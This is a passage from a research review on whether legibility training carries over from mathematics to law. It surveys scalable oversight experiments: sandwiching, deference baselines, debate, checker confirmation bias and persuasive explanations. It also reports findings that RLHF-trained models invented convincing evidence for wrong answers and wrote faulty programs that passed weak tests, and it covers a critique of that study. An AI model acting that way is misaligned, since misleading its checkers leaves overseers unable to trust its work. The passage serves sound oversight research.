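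Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, compared mathematics, science and commonsense questions. Four models wrote out their reasoning, and seven others were given that reasoning and answered the same questions. The researchers define "verifiability" as the share of questions on which the second model reached the first model's answer, whether or not that answer was correct. They also had the first models insert an error into their reasoning, and measured how often this made the second models change answers they had got right on their own.

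| Questions | Reached the same answer | Abandoned a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96.6% | 49.2% |
| Simpler word problems (SVAMP) | 96.0% | 40.4% |
| Science (ARC) | 81.9% | 27.9% |
| Commonsense (CQA) | 80.5% | 29.9% |

Nearly half of the gap between mathematics (GSM8K) and science in the first column comes from one model, Mistral-7B, which reached the same answer on only 42% of the science questions. Without it, the gap shrinks from about 15 points to 8.

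The last column shows why following an argument differs from checking it. The models followed mathematical reasoning most reliably, and flawed mathematical reasoning also misled them most often. The prompt contributed to this by telling them to answer "using the logic provided". A legibility experiment should ask checkers to accept or reject the answer instead. Aggarwal and colleagues say they couldn't separate the effect of the task from that of prior knowledge, because most of the models already knew the answers to most of the science and commonsense questions.

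How reliably answers can be checked may vary even within mathematics. Fang and colleagues had a model compare each proof with a reference solution eight times and accept the proof only if no review found an error. Experts then graded 600 of the proofs, 100 from each field. Among the proofs the model had accepted, the share in which experts found errors ranged from 6.8% in mathematical analysis to 11.4% in differential geometry, but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely (2.4–13.4% and 5.6–19.2%).

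These shares also differ from false acceptance rates because they depend on how many proofs were wrong. The experts accepted 55% of the analysis proofs but only 38% of the differential geometry proofs. A judge that accepted 80% of correct proofs and 7% of incorrect ones in both fields would produce shares of 6.8% and 12.6%. The model may therefore have been equally accurate in both fields, with a higher share in differential geometry because more of the proofs there were wrong.

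Other fields, such as medicine, are mixed too. In *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (2025), one model checked reasoning about causes in clinical questions with 98% accuracy, but its accuracy on compositional grounding was only 49%. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found less contrast among seven types of question about medical images. Error rates overlapped heavily, and the checking models' main mistake in every type was accepting wrong answers. A single score for medicine could hide either pattern, so researchers should also sort questions by the reasoning they require.

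### Separating verifiability from what changes with it

Contract opinions are less verifiable than school mathematics, but they are also harder and longer, require more background knowledge, and have less reliable labels. Any of these differences could make the gain shrink along the sequence. Seven domains give only seven gains, too few to separate the explanations statistically. Researchers therefore have to match the domains on each factor or vary that factor within a domain.

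In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) offer a way to match difficulty across domains. They had 15 models attempt each problem 64 times and measured difficulty by the average success rate. They split the problems into four difficulty groups and, where possible, gave the checking models four correct and four incorrect solutions per problem. On harder problems, the checkers accepted fewer correct solutions, but the share of incorrect ones they caught showed no clear trend. If people behave the same way, a false acceptance rate that rises along the sequence of domains would point to a cause other than difficulty. One possible cause is the writer's skill, because stronger models made errors that were harder to catch.

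Success rates need a correction for guessing. GPQA questions have four options and LSAT puzzles have five, so guessing would score 25% and 20%. Working alone, Phi-3-Mini scored 27% on GPQA and 20% on LSAT. It also scored 21% on MATH, but only that score reflects real ability, since MATH problems have no options to guess from. The three similar scores therefore don't show that the tests are equally hard for it.

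To keep answer length from confounding the comparison between domains, researchers could ask for answers of about 300 words in every domain and drop those that are much longer or shorter. To measure the effect of length, they could also request 150-word and 600-word answers to the same questions. If the gain from legibility training were as small on 600-word mathematics solutions as on 600-word contract opinions, length would explain the difference between domains better than subject would.

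To test whether background knowledge explains the break in the gain between domains, researchers could give half the checkers reference material in science and law. They could also use mathematics problems that depend on an obscure theorem and print the theorem for only half the checkers. Background knowledge would explain the break if the gain returned in science when checkers had the facts and disappeared in mathematics when they lacked the theorem.

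**Label quality.** Labels differ across fields in their kinds of defects as well as their error rates. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a test of hard questions from many disciplines. In some fields, most of the defects it found were clear errors, while in others reviewers often couldn't determine whether the content was correct.

Researchers can easily match random label errors across domains by adding errors to accurate labels. If they estimate that 15% of the contract labels are wrong, they can reverse a random 15% of the mathematics labels and score the same judgements again. If the gains in mathematics and contracts then matched, label errors alone could account for the apparent decline. Random reversals can't reproduce the errors that occur when experts all make the same mistake.

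Legal questions matched to school mathematics in length and difficulty leave out most of what clients ask lawyers, so researchers should also test an ordinary set of legal questions. If the gain held on the matched set but declined on the ordinary one, legibility would have carried over to law, but people checking real memos would still get little benefit from it.

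## Testing non-expert checkers on tasks that experts can grade

The proposed test on contract opinions uses checkers with no legal training and lawyers who can tell which opinions are right. AI safety researchers have used similar setups since 2022 to study how people can supervise models with more expertise than they have. Their experiments didn't measure legibility, but they revealed several problems that a legibility test would share.

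### Sandwiching

Ajeya Cotra proposed the basic design, called sandwiching, in 2021 in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Sandwiching tests non-experts on a task where the model knows more than they do and experts can grade the result. In one of Cotra's examples, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model without consulting clinicians or the medical literature. Clinicians then judge how well they did. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a model more capable than any human, except that experts can still find their mistakes.

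*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first experiment based on this proposal. The experiment simplified the proposal by letting people only chat with the model, not retrain it, and by using answer keys in place of experts. Five people answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a test that covers many school and professional subjects. Five others answered questions from QuALITY about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Each person answered 100 questions with the model's help and then 100 different ones without it.

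| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model beat either one alone by a wide margin, but the figures for people come from only four participants per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group who had beaten the model without help; one scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY. This was reasonable because the design requires people who know less than the model, but they acknowledge that the exclusion makes it harder to see cases where the model's help is useless. They also revealed the right answer after each question, which is impossible in a domain without an answer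 key.

Participants were often overconfident. On 84 of the MMLU questions, their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, but only 81% of those answers were right.

### From answering questions to checking outputs

Participants in Bowman and colleagues' study could keep questioning the model until an explanation made sense, so their scores don't show how easy any particular answer was to check. In a legibility test, people would accept or reject a fixed text. For the contract opinions, researchers would randomly assign each non-expert to read either the legibility-trained model's opinions or the control model's.

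Researchers could instead randomise question by question, so that everyone checks some opinions from each model. This cancels out differences in skill between people, but the trust someone develops in one model may carry over to the other. In either version, nobody should see both opinions on the same question, because reading one would help them judge the other.

Both groups must also judge the same final answers. Otherwise a more accurate model can look more legible because its opinions are more often right. An even split of correct and incorrect opinions removes that advantage, but the two models may still be wrong about different questions. If the more accurate model errs only on obscure points of law, people will miss more of its errors, and its writing will look less legible than it is. If both opinions on a question reach the same conclusion, such as that clause 12 allows early termination,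 the question's difficulty can't explain why people judge one opinion more accurately than the other.

The simplest way to get such pairs is to keep only the questions on which the models agree, but this can leave few wrong answers. If each model is right on 75% of 400 yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, both will be right on 225 and both wrong on only 25. Models trained from the same starting point probably share more errors than independence would predict. Alternatively, researchers could give both models the same answer and ask each for an opinion that supports it, much as Kim and Lee's translator had to end with the solver's answer. Every question would then produce a pair, but some opinions would be advocacy rather than honest mistakes, because they would defend answers that the model would not have given itself.

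### The deference baseline

The deference baseline is the accuracy a checker would get by accepting every answer the model gives. If a model is right 75% of the time, a checker who accepts all its answers scores 75% without checking any of them.

This baseline is hard to beat. Let p be the model's accuracy, H the share of correct outputs that people accept, and F the false acceptance rate. People's accuracy is pH + (1 − p)(1 − F), which is higher than p only if

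(1 − F) / (1 − H) > p / (1 − p)

The left side is the rate at which people reject wrong outputs divided by the rate at which they reject right ones. This ratio has to be above 3 with a model that is right 75% of the time, and above 19 with one that is right 95% of the time. Someone who rejects 40% of wrong opinions and 15% of right ones has some ability to tell them apart, but scores only about 74% on the first model, less than the 75% they would get by accepting everything. Their checking could still be worthwhile, since accepting a wrong opinion usually does more harm than rejecting a right one.

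If half the outputs are correct, a checker who accepts all of them scores only 50%. But an even mix also removes a pressure to defer found in ordinary use, where people trust a model because it is usually right. A legibility experiment could give one group the even mix to measure the gain from training, and a second group the model's natural mix to find out whether people who know its record still check its work.

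### What explains the 2022 gains

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), who also created FindTheFlaws, suspected that people in the 2022 experiment had done less checking than their scores suggested. In *Confirmation Bias*, they reanalysed the conversations. On MMLU, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, against 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. People did best when they sent no messages. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model.

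Recchia and colleagues propose that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest. If people knew 43% of the answers and guessed among four options otherwise, they would score 57% alone, as they did. If they instead accepted the model's answers on the other 57% of questions, and 57% of those answers were right, they would score about 76% by this rough calculation, close to the actual 75.4%. The model was probably less accurate on questions that people found hard, so the close match is partly luck, but the strategy requires no skill at judging the model's arguments.

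Conversation length is weaker evidence, because people ask more about harder questions, and length had no significant relationship with accuracy on QuALITY. The same calculation gives 72% on that task, about 5 points below the actual score. People could also search the story for the quotes the model gave them, so some of the gain may well have come from real checking.

If the strategy explains the MMLU result, the gain should shrink as models improve, because people will know fewer things that the model doesn't.

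### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues then looked for questions that people knew little about. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. People answered alone, talked to GPT-3.5, and then answered again. The researchers had asked the model each question beforehand and chose each person's questions so that the model had answered exactly three of the four correctly. Half the participants also read two arguments written by the model, one for each possible answer.

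Before talking to the model, people were right 55% of the time. Afterwards, those who hadn't seen the arguments scored 69%, significantly below the deference baseline of 75%. Those who had seen them scored 73%, which wasn't significantly different from the baseline. Seeing the arguments gave no significant overall advantage.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, gives enough detail to show why people fell short. Each person had one question that the model had originally answered wrong, and people got 72 of these 192 questions right (37.5%). Since their overall accuracy was 71%, they must have been right on about 82% of the others. They therefore departed from the model's answer only about twice as often when it was wrong as when it was right, and they needed to do so more than three times as often.

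Even the 72 successes overstate the checkers' ability. In 20 of those conversations, the model had switched to the right answer. In 40, people noticed that the model contradicted itself, combined information from different replies, or did both. The rest included slips, lucky guesses, and one case where the person already knew the answer.

People who had read both arguments did better on the questions where the model's original answer was wrong. This comparison wasn't planned and rests on one question per person, but the result fits the arguments' purpose of keeping people from settling on one answer too early. A legibility experiment could include the same condition. If an argument for the opposite conclusion helped people catch errors in the control's opinions as much as legibility training did, it would take much less work than the training.

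### Research that increased confidence in wrong answers

Looking things up is a much better way to check an answer than seven minutes of conversation with a chatbot. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 British freelancers 48 questions from similar fields, with about 20 minutes to research each one online. People gave a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, revised the probability, did their research and revised it again. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. Half also received research questions from GPT-4 that were meant to help them check its answer.

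The group with the research questions scored 73% and the group without them 74%, and the difference wasn't significant. Neither group beat the 75% they would have scored by accepting everything. Among the 67 people in the first of two waves, those with the research questions did slightly but significantly worse. Experts reviewed the research questions for the 12 problems that GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

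More worryingly, people became more confident in the model's answer after their research even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less than it did for right answers, so they weren't completely blind to the errors. But some participants treated a failure to find contradicting evidence as confirmation. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. The bias persisted in the second wave, where participants earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

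Legibility training could make non-expert checkers more confident without helping them catch more errors. Suppose a legal opinion contains ten claims, one of which is false, and a reader looks up three of them at random. There is a 70% chance that all three are true and the reader trusts the opinion more than before. If the legibility-trained model's clear citations let the reader check six claims in the same time, the chance of missing the false claim falls to 40%. But if the citations only make each check more satisfying, and the reader still stops after three, the reader could become more confident while being just as likely to miss the false claim. Researchers could find out which happens by recording people's verdicts before and after they consult the sources, and which claims they look up.

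Recchia and colleagues report that a separate group of ten people, who did the research without seeing the model's answers, also averaged 73%. Two members scored about 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%. With only ten people, the average is imprecise, but the wide spread suggests that a short test of research skill beforehand would help researchers compare people of similar skill. The results also suggest adding a group that sees only the contract question, to check whether reading an opinion helps at all.

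Recchia and colleagues tested simple forms of help on two-choice questions, and they say their null results reveal little about the prospects for supervising advanced models more generally. They didn't test debates with several rounds, and expert judges or easier material might produce less bias. The main experiment was designed to detect a gain of about four questions in 48, so it could have missed a smaller one. Everyone read answers written in the same way, so the null results don't count against legibility training.

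### When wrong answers fool nobody

Debate is another proposed way to supervise a more capable model. Two models argue for different answers, and a person decides between them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), non-expert human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer, and 60% without help. The debaters could read a story that the judges couldn't, so part of the benefit may have come from learning what was in the story.

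Researchers at New York University wanted a gap in understanding instead. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which five people who couldn't program saw a short program, an input and two possible outputs. After a debate or a consultancy, they had to decide which output was correct. The consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so a participant who always agreed with the consultant would have scored around 50%.

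| Pilot | Model | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier programs | GPT-4 Turbo | 8 of 10 right | 10 of 10 right |
| Harder programs | Claude 3 Opus | 8 of 10 right | 9 of 10 right |

The team dropped the project because the models were bad at defending wrong answers. On easy programs, Claude 3 Opus often refused or argued for the right answer. On harder ones, the models made obvious mistakes whichever answer they were defending. One consultant claimed that 14 is less than 5, and another defended a wrong output by appealing to the program's "abstract" logic. The judges hardly used the search engine provided, and at least one worked through a program step by step despite having no training.

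The postmortem doesn't count this as evidence against debate. When non-experts are right in 19 of 20 consultancies, the experiment hasn't recreated the situation it was meant to study, in which a model can exploit what people don't know. A legibility test could fail the same way if non-experts already reject nearly all of the control's wrong opinions. A small pilot with only the control would reveal this before the full experiment.

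### Adding a critic for a weaker judge

More recent experiments on debate have used models as judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A second copy of the model, acting as critic, could agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the solver defended its own answer without a critic.

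The critic helped in three of five pairings of strong and weak models. Judges mainly became better at rejecting wrong solutions. Their false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected stayed about the same. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. Those judges also did less checking of their own when a critic was present. For one of them, the share of correct verdicts that involved such checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one.

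Elasky and colleagues measured the judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions, because plain accuracy rewards a judge that always gives the more common verdict. A discussion of their later article, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), describes a judge, Claude Opus 4.5, that accepted every solution Claude Opus 4.6 defended. Its accuracy was 60.8%, but its macro-F1 was only 0.378.

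The later article adds mathematics and reports gains in five of eight combinations of model and subject. A commenter objected that macro-F1 can give a judge a higher score merely for a more even mix of verdicts. Elasky and colleagues replied by reporting balanced accuracy, which also rose in those five cases, by 6 to 14 points. But the size of a gain depends on what the debate is compared with, as their macro-F1 scores in mathematics show.

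| Judge | Solution only | Solution and its solver's defence | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

All three judges did worse after hearing the solver defend its answer. For gpt-oss-20B, the debate only undid that harm. The defence had no consistent effect on code or logic, so this isn't a general rule, but it shows that more explanation from an answer's author can make a checker less accurate. This is another reason for legibility studies to include some non-experts who see only the conclusion.

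It's also unclear how much the successful judges were checking. The paper reports that they usually worked through the problem themselves, but the later article suggests that much of the gain probably came from judges "rubber stamping" a critic that was better than they were. Judges did much worse when the critic was wrong, though those problems were probably also harder. If the article is right, the judges were still deferring, but to the critic instead of the solver.

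Elasky and colleagues tested only tasks with definite answers and present any benefit for open-ended work as a hypothesis. A legibility experiment could test that hypothesis by giving half the non-experts in each group a short critique of the opinion. This would show whether legibility training still helps when a critic has already pointed out the weakest step.

### Replacing people with models

Model-only sandwiching uses a weak model as the non-expert, a strong one as the expert, or both. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used weaker models in place of human judges, as Elasky and colleagues did later. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) replaced the expert, using feedback from stronger Claude models to train one small model to write short stories and another to plan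 AI safety experiments. This shows that the approach can be applied to open-ended tasks for which human experts would be slow and expensive.

Researchers can run a version with models in place of the human checkers in hours, and repeat it with many prompts, control models and subjects, so it is useful for discarding bad designs before hiring anyone. It is much less useful for predicting how people will behave. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, debate beat consultancy by 10 points with human judges (88% against 78%) but by 22 points with model judges (76% against 54%). Using the model judges' results to estimate the benefit to people would have more than doubled it.

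Weak models and people also fail for different reasons. People get tired or run out of time to read, whereas a weak model may share the strong model's blind spots if both come from the same family. Legibility training already rewards a model for convincing a small verifier, so a test with another small model doesn't show whether the gain extends to people.

Using a strong model as the expert creates the opposite risk. Ye and Benton defined success as a high score from the expert model, so any work that model scored too highly counted as good. They acknowledge that this simplifies real experts' preferences. In a legibility test, a strong model might also miss the same legal errors as the opinion's author. At a minimum, human lawyers should label a random sample of the opinions to measure how often this happens.

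### When models overtake the experts

Sandwiching works only while the model is more capable than the non-experts and less capable than the experts, and that period can be short. When Elasky and colleagues looked for test material in 2026, their models had already reached the limit of what the labels could measure on several problem sets, including HumanEval+, an extended version of the set that supplied the easier programs for the NYU pilots. In FindTheFlaws, models from 2024 and 2025 were already about as good as outside experts at judging solutions in law and surgery.

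Expert grading becomes unreliable as soon as the model is more accurate than the experts. Suppose lawyers are right on 90% of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the model is right on 95%, and their errors are independent. The lawyers will mark 140 of the model's answers wrong, but 95 of those answers will be correct. A non-expert who accepted those 95 answers would look gullible, and a model whose clear writing helped people recognise them as correct would look less legible than its control.

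Researchers can respond by using a weaker model, such as an older or smaller one, that makes mistakes lawyers can still identify. They can apply legibility training to it in the same way. But its errors may be easier to see than those of the models people will use, so any gain from the training might not carry over to those models.

Experts can keep up with newer models for longer if they have more resources. A panel of lawyers with a week, a law library and critiques from other models can grade questions that one lawyer would get wrong in an hour. QuALITY takes this idea further, because the people who set the upper score of 93.5% needed only enough time to read the story, without any special training. Researchers could likewise withhold half of a long contract from the checkers and let the graders read all of it. That would test whether an opinion conveys the relevant clauses, but lacking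 information is different from lacking skill, which is why the NYU team moved from stories to code.

Other designs don't need experts to know more than the model. Researchers could ask questions about an invented country's legal code, with rules that let a program work out the answers. Checkers could also judge predictions about how a court will decide a pending appeal, or whether a proposed experiment will produce a certain result, and researchers would score those judgments once the outcome was known. Outcomes are imperfect labels, since a well-reasoned prediction can turn out wrong, and some take years to arrive. But they don't become less reliable as models improve.

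## Separating better checkability from style and persuasion

If non-experts judge the legibility-trained model's contract opinions more accurately than the control's, the opinions may make mistakes easier to find, or they may sound more authoritative, so that people stop rejecting right answers they couldn't follow. Either effect could raise balanced accuracy, but clients are better protected only if people catch more of the mistakes.

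Checkable writing makes errors easier to find, so people accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, while persuasive writing makes people accept more of both. In signal detection terms, checkability raises sensitivity and persuasion shifts bias toward acceptance. The same piece of writing can do both.

### Numbered steps in mathematics and in law

A stylistic feature that helps readers check a text in one domain can merely make it more persuasive in another. In the problem about Shawna's father, a numbered step that reads "Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15" puts the mistake on its own line, where a reader can compare it with the question. A legal opinion can also be laid out in numbered steps: (1) clause 12 allows early termination, (2) the client has given notice, and (3) the client may therefore terminate. If clause 12 applies only to the supplier, the numbering doesn't help a reader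 notice the mistake, and it may suggest that someone has already checked.

A model could therefore carry the habit of numbering its steps from mathematics to law without carrying over any of the benefit.

### Explanations that raise acceptance of everything

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed persuasion of this kind in 14 models that judged answers to questions about images (*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*). They kept each answer fixed and changed only its explanation. On average, adding a plain explanation cut the rejection of wrong answers from 42.4% to 29.7% and the rejection of right answers from 23.3% to 12.6%. The judges became more willing to accept answers, with no clear change in their ability to tell right from wrong. Their overall accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points, so a study that reported only accuracy would have missed most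 of the harm.

The specific claims in the explanations seem to have persuaded the judges. Generic text unrelated to the question made the judges slightly more likely to reject an answer, and an explanation taken from another question made them much more likely to do so. Cai and colleagues also tried 41 persuasion techniques, which on average worked no better than a plain explanation.

People may not learn to resist persuasion unless they find out when they were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a series of reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When they saw the right answer after each conversation, they came to trust the assistant 67% of the time if it was always right and 21% of the time if it was always wrong. Without that feedback, the always-right assistant persuaded them 38% of the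 time and the always-wrong one 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. Someone who reads legal memos may wait years for such feedback or never get it.

### Balanced verifiability

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a score for how well a model's explanations help checkers judge its answers. They collect two judgements of each answer, one based on the question and answer alone and one with the model's explanation added. The judgements without the explanation sort the answers into four groups, and the score is

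v_bal = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4

Each v is the share of one group that checkers judge correctly when they have the explanation. The table shows the four groups and the results for two models on GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

| Group | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted without the explanation (FP) | 0.073 | 0.595 |
| Wrong answers rejected without the explanation (TN) | 0.263 | 0.764 |
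| Right answers rejected without the explanation (FN) | 0.950 | 0.893 |
| Right answers accepted without the explanation (TP) | 0.991 | 0.963 |
| Balanced verifiability | 0.569 | 0.804 |

For DeepSeek-V3, the four shares are 0.073, 0.263, 0.950 and 0.991, which average 0.569. A checker who accepted every answer would score 0, 0, 1 and 1, averaging 0.5, so the checkers were close to accepting everything DeepSeek-V3 wrote. A checker who ignored the explanations and never changed a verdict would score 0, 1, 0 and 1, which also averages 0.5. Researchers therefore need to report the four shares as well as the average.

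DeepSeek-V3's low score is uncertain because half of it depends on the few questions the model got wrong. It was right 95.9% of the time, so it missed only about eight in every 200. The procedure may also have lowered the score. The checkers, which were small models, could reason in writing before judging an answer shown without an explanation, but had to judge immediately when an explanation was included.

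### How well the model checkers match people

Zhu and colleagues chose this procedure because it came closest to how people judged. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a screening test judged answers to 40 competition problems, ten from each group. Each student saw eight answers alone and eight others with explanations. They had up to four minutes per problem and could not use scratch paper.

The students were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% of the time with them. The difference is about four judgements out of 152, too few to show that the explanations lowered their accuracy. The students could probably work out many of the answers themselves, so the explanations had little to add.

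The model checkers and the students agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for answers alone and 0.50 for answers with explanations. On this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If both groups accepted about half the answers, a kappa of 0.50 means they disagreed on roughly a quarter. The study's other results come only from model checkers. Since the students judged only mathematics, it's unknown whether the models judge factual questions as people do. The study didn't test legal reasoning separately.

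### More accurate models, better hidden errors

Zhu and colleagues followed two open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, through their training. After pretraining, the models learned to imitate good answers. They then went through preference training, which teaches a model to produce the kind of response judges prefer, followed by a final stage. The table shows Tulu 3.1 on GSM8K. The two middle columns show averages, one for the two groups of wrong answers and one for the two groups of right answers.

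| Stage | Accuracy | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted | Balanced verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 32.4% | 80% | 67% | 0.737 |
| Imitation | 65.9% | 79% | 91% | 0.854 |
| Preference training | 82.2% | 71% | 93% | 0.823 |
| Final model | 88.2% | 74% | 94% | 0.839 |

Balanced verifiability was 5 to 13 points higher at the end of training than after pretraining, for both models on all four benchmarks, although the researchers describe it as stagnant during training. But the rise came almost entirely from checkers becoming more willing to accept right answers.

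After preference training, checkers accepted more right answers and rejected fewer wrong ones in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, as one would expect if the training had made explanations more persuasive. Rejections of wrong answers fell by 2 to 8 points. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the training made wrong explanations more fluent. But the models also got more questions right, so the remaining errors may have been subtler.

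Larger and more capable models didn't write more checkable explanations either. Among seven models tested on five benchmarks, the more accurate ones tended to have lower checkability scores, mainly because checkers accepted their wrong answers. Llama 4 Maverick was one clear exception. It solved 90.3% of the competition problems and had the highest checkability score on them, 0.833.

### Changing the style without adding information

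Zhu and colleagues also had Tulu 3.1 rewrite explanations written by three small models without changing the answers. One version put each calculation, fact or inference in its own numbered step, one used formal language, and one removed repetition. Every version lowered balanced verifiability on GSM8K for every model, by up to 8 points. The effects were inconsistent on the other benchmarks.

The results for numbered steps are directly relevant to the comparison between mathematics and law. The table shows how numbering the steps changed the checkers' verdicts, in percentage points, on GSM8K and on MMLU's exam questions.

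| Explanations from | GSM8K: wrong answers rejected | GSM8K: right answers accepted | MMLU: wrong answers rejected | MMLU: right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6 | −3 | +7 | +1 |
| Tulu 3.1 | −3 | −3 | −4 | +5 |
| OLMo 2 | −5 | +1 | −7 | +9 |

On MMLU, numbered steps made checkers accept more of both the right and the wrong answers from Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2. Balanced verifiability didn't fall for either model, so that score alone wouldn't have shown the persuasion. For Llama 3.1 8B, numbered steps helped checkers reject wrong answers.

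The GSM8K results are more surprising, because separate steps ought to help in school mathematics. Students in Zhou and colleagues' experiment did better when they saw a solution one step at a time. The GSM8K checkers were models, which may not benefit from a layout designed for human readers. The small model that did the rewriting may also have made errors harder to notice.

Hedged language helped little. The researchers measured each model's confidence in three ways and rewrote its least confident explanations to sound uncertain. If low confidence reliably signaled a wrong answer, hedging only those explanations should have worked best. In most cases, hedging all of them or none worked at least as well, and the gains were typically under 2 points.

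### What did help checkers

The two methods that worked both added information to the explanations. In reflect-and-rephrase, a model compares an explanation with other attempts at the same problem and rewrites it to point out where they disagree. This raised balanced verifiability by 2 to 8 points on the two mathematics benchmarks but didn't consistently help on factual questions. In oracle-rephrase, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks each claim in an explanation, and the rewritten version has a note beside any claim that Sonnet judged false or couldn't verify. This added 3 to 9 points on two factual benchmarks.

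These results are evidence against easy transfer. Each subject needed its own kind of information, and legibility training on mathematics would not obviously teach a model to supply the kind that law requires. Someone checking an opinion on clause 12 needs the exact wording of the clause and perhaps a recent court decision. A model that has learned to show every multiplication may still leave both out.

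This evidence is indirect, however, because both methods rewrite finished explanations, and Zhu and colleagues didn't train any model to write this way. A note that a claim is false also nearly gives checkers the verdict, so they may have deferred to it instead of checking the argument. Legibility training might teach a broader habit of giving readers whatever they need, and results from these rewriting methods can't rule that out.

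### Training models to win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an earlier warning, based on human judgements, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a model to earn high scores from an automated stand-in for human judges. For questions about the QuALITY stories, the researchers used one stand-in trained on people's general preferences among chatbot responses and another trained on people's judgements of arguments about such stories. For APPS, a set of programming problems, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because people tended to check programs with a few simple tests they wrote themselves.

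They then had people judge outputs from before and after the training, using 250 questions from each set. Thirty-five people had three minutes per QuALITY question and could consult the story. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run it.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
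| QuALITY, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. The false acceptance rates cover only questions that both versions of a model got wrong, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions the model failed. With the second reward, people were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

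The trained models invented more convincing evidence for their wrong answers about the stories and defended those answers more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, false acceptance rose much less.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the experiment's code had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The automated judge never saw the story. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

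Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three rewards, with a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and it no longer fell as the reward rose. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but still didn't fall as the reward rose, so the change of model may explain part of the difference. They didn't repeat the tests with people. In the programming task, the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they didn't retrain that model.

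Wen and colleagues replied to the critique in its forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They said shortened inputs are common, and that hiding the story from the judge simulates people who have no time to check long documents.

The critique greatly weakens the evidence that ordinary preference training misleads people. But the flawed version is still relevant to legal memos, because a lay reader who hasn't seen the statute is in much the same position as a judge that hasn't seen the story. Rewarding a model for convincing that reader would probably teach it to sound right. Prover-verifier training guards against this only on problems that have an answer key.

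### Style-swap controls

Researchers can separate an opinion's content (its claims, quotations and citations) from its style (its layout, tone and phrasing) by having a model or a person rewrite it. The table shows the result that should come from each control if legibility training improved the content, and the result that should come if it changed only the style.

| Control | If checkable content produced the gain | If style alone produced the gain |
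|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the control model's opinions in the trained model's style | People judge them no better than before | People judge them as well as the trained model's |
| Rewrite the trained model's opinions in a plain style | Most of the gain remains | The gain disappears |
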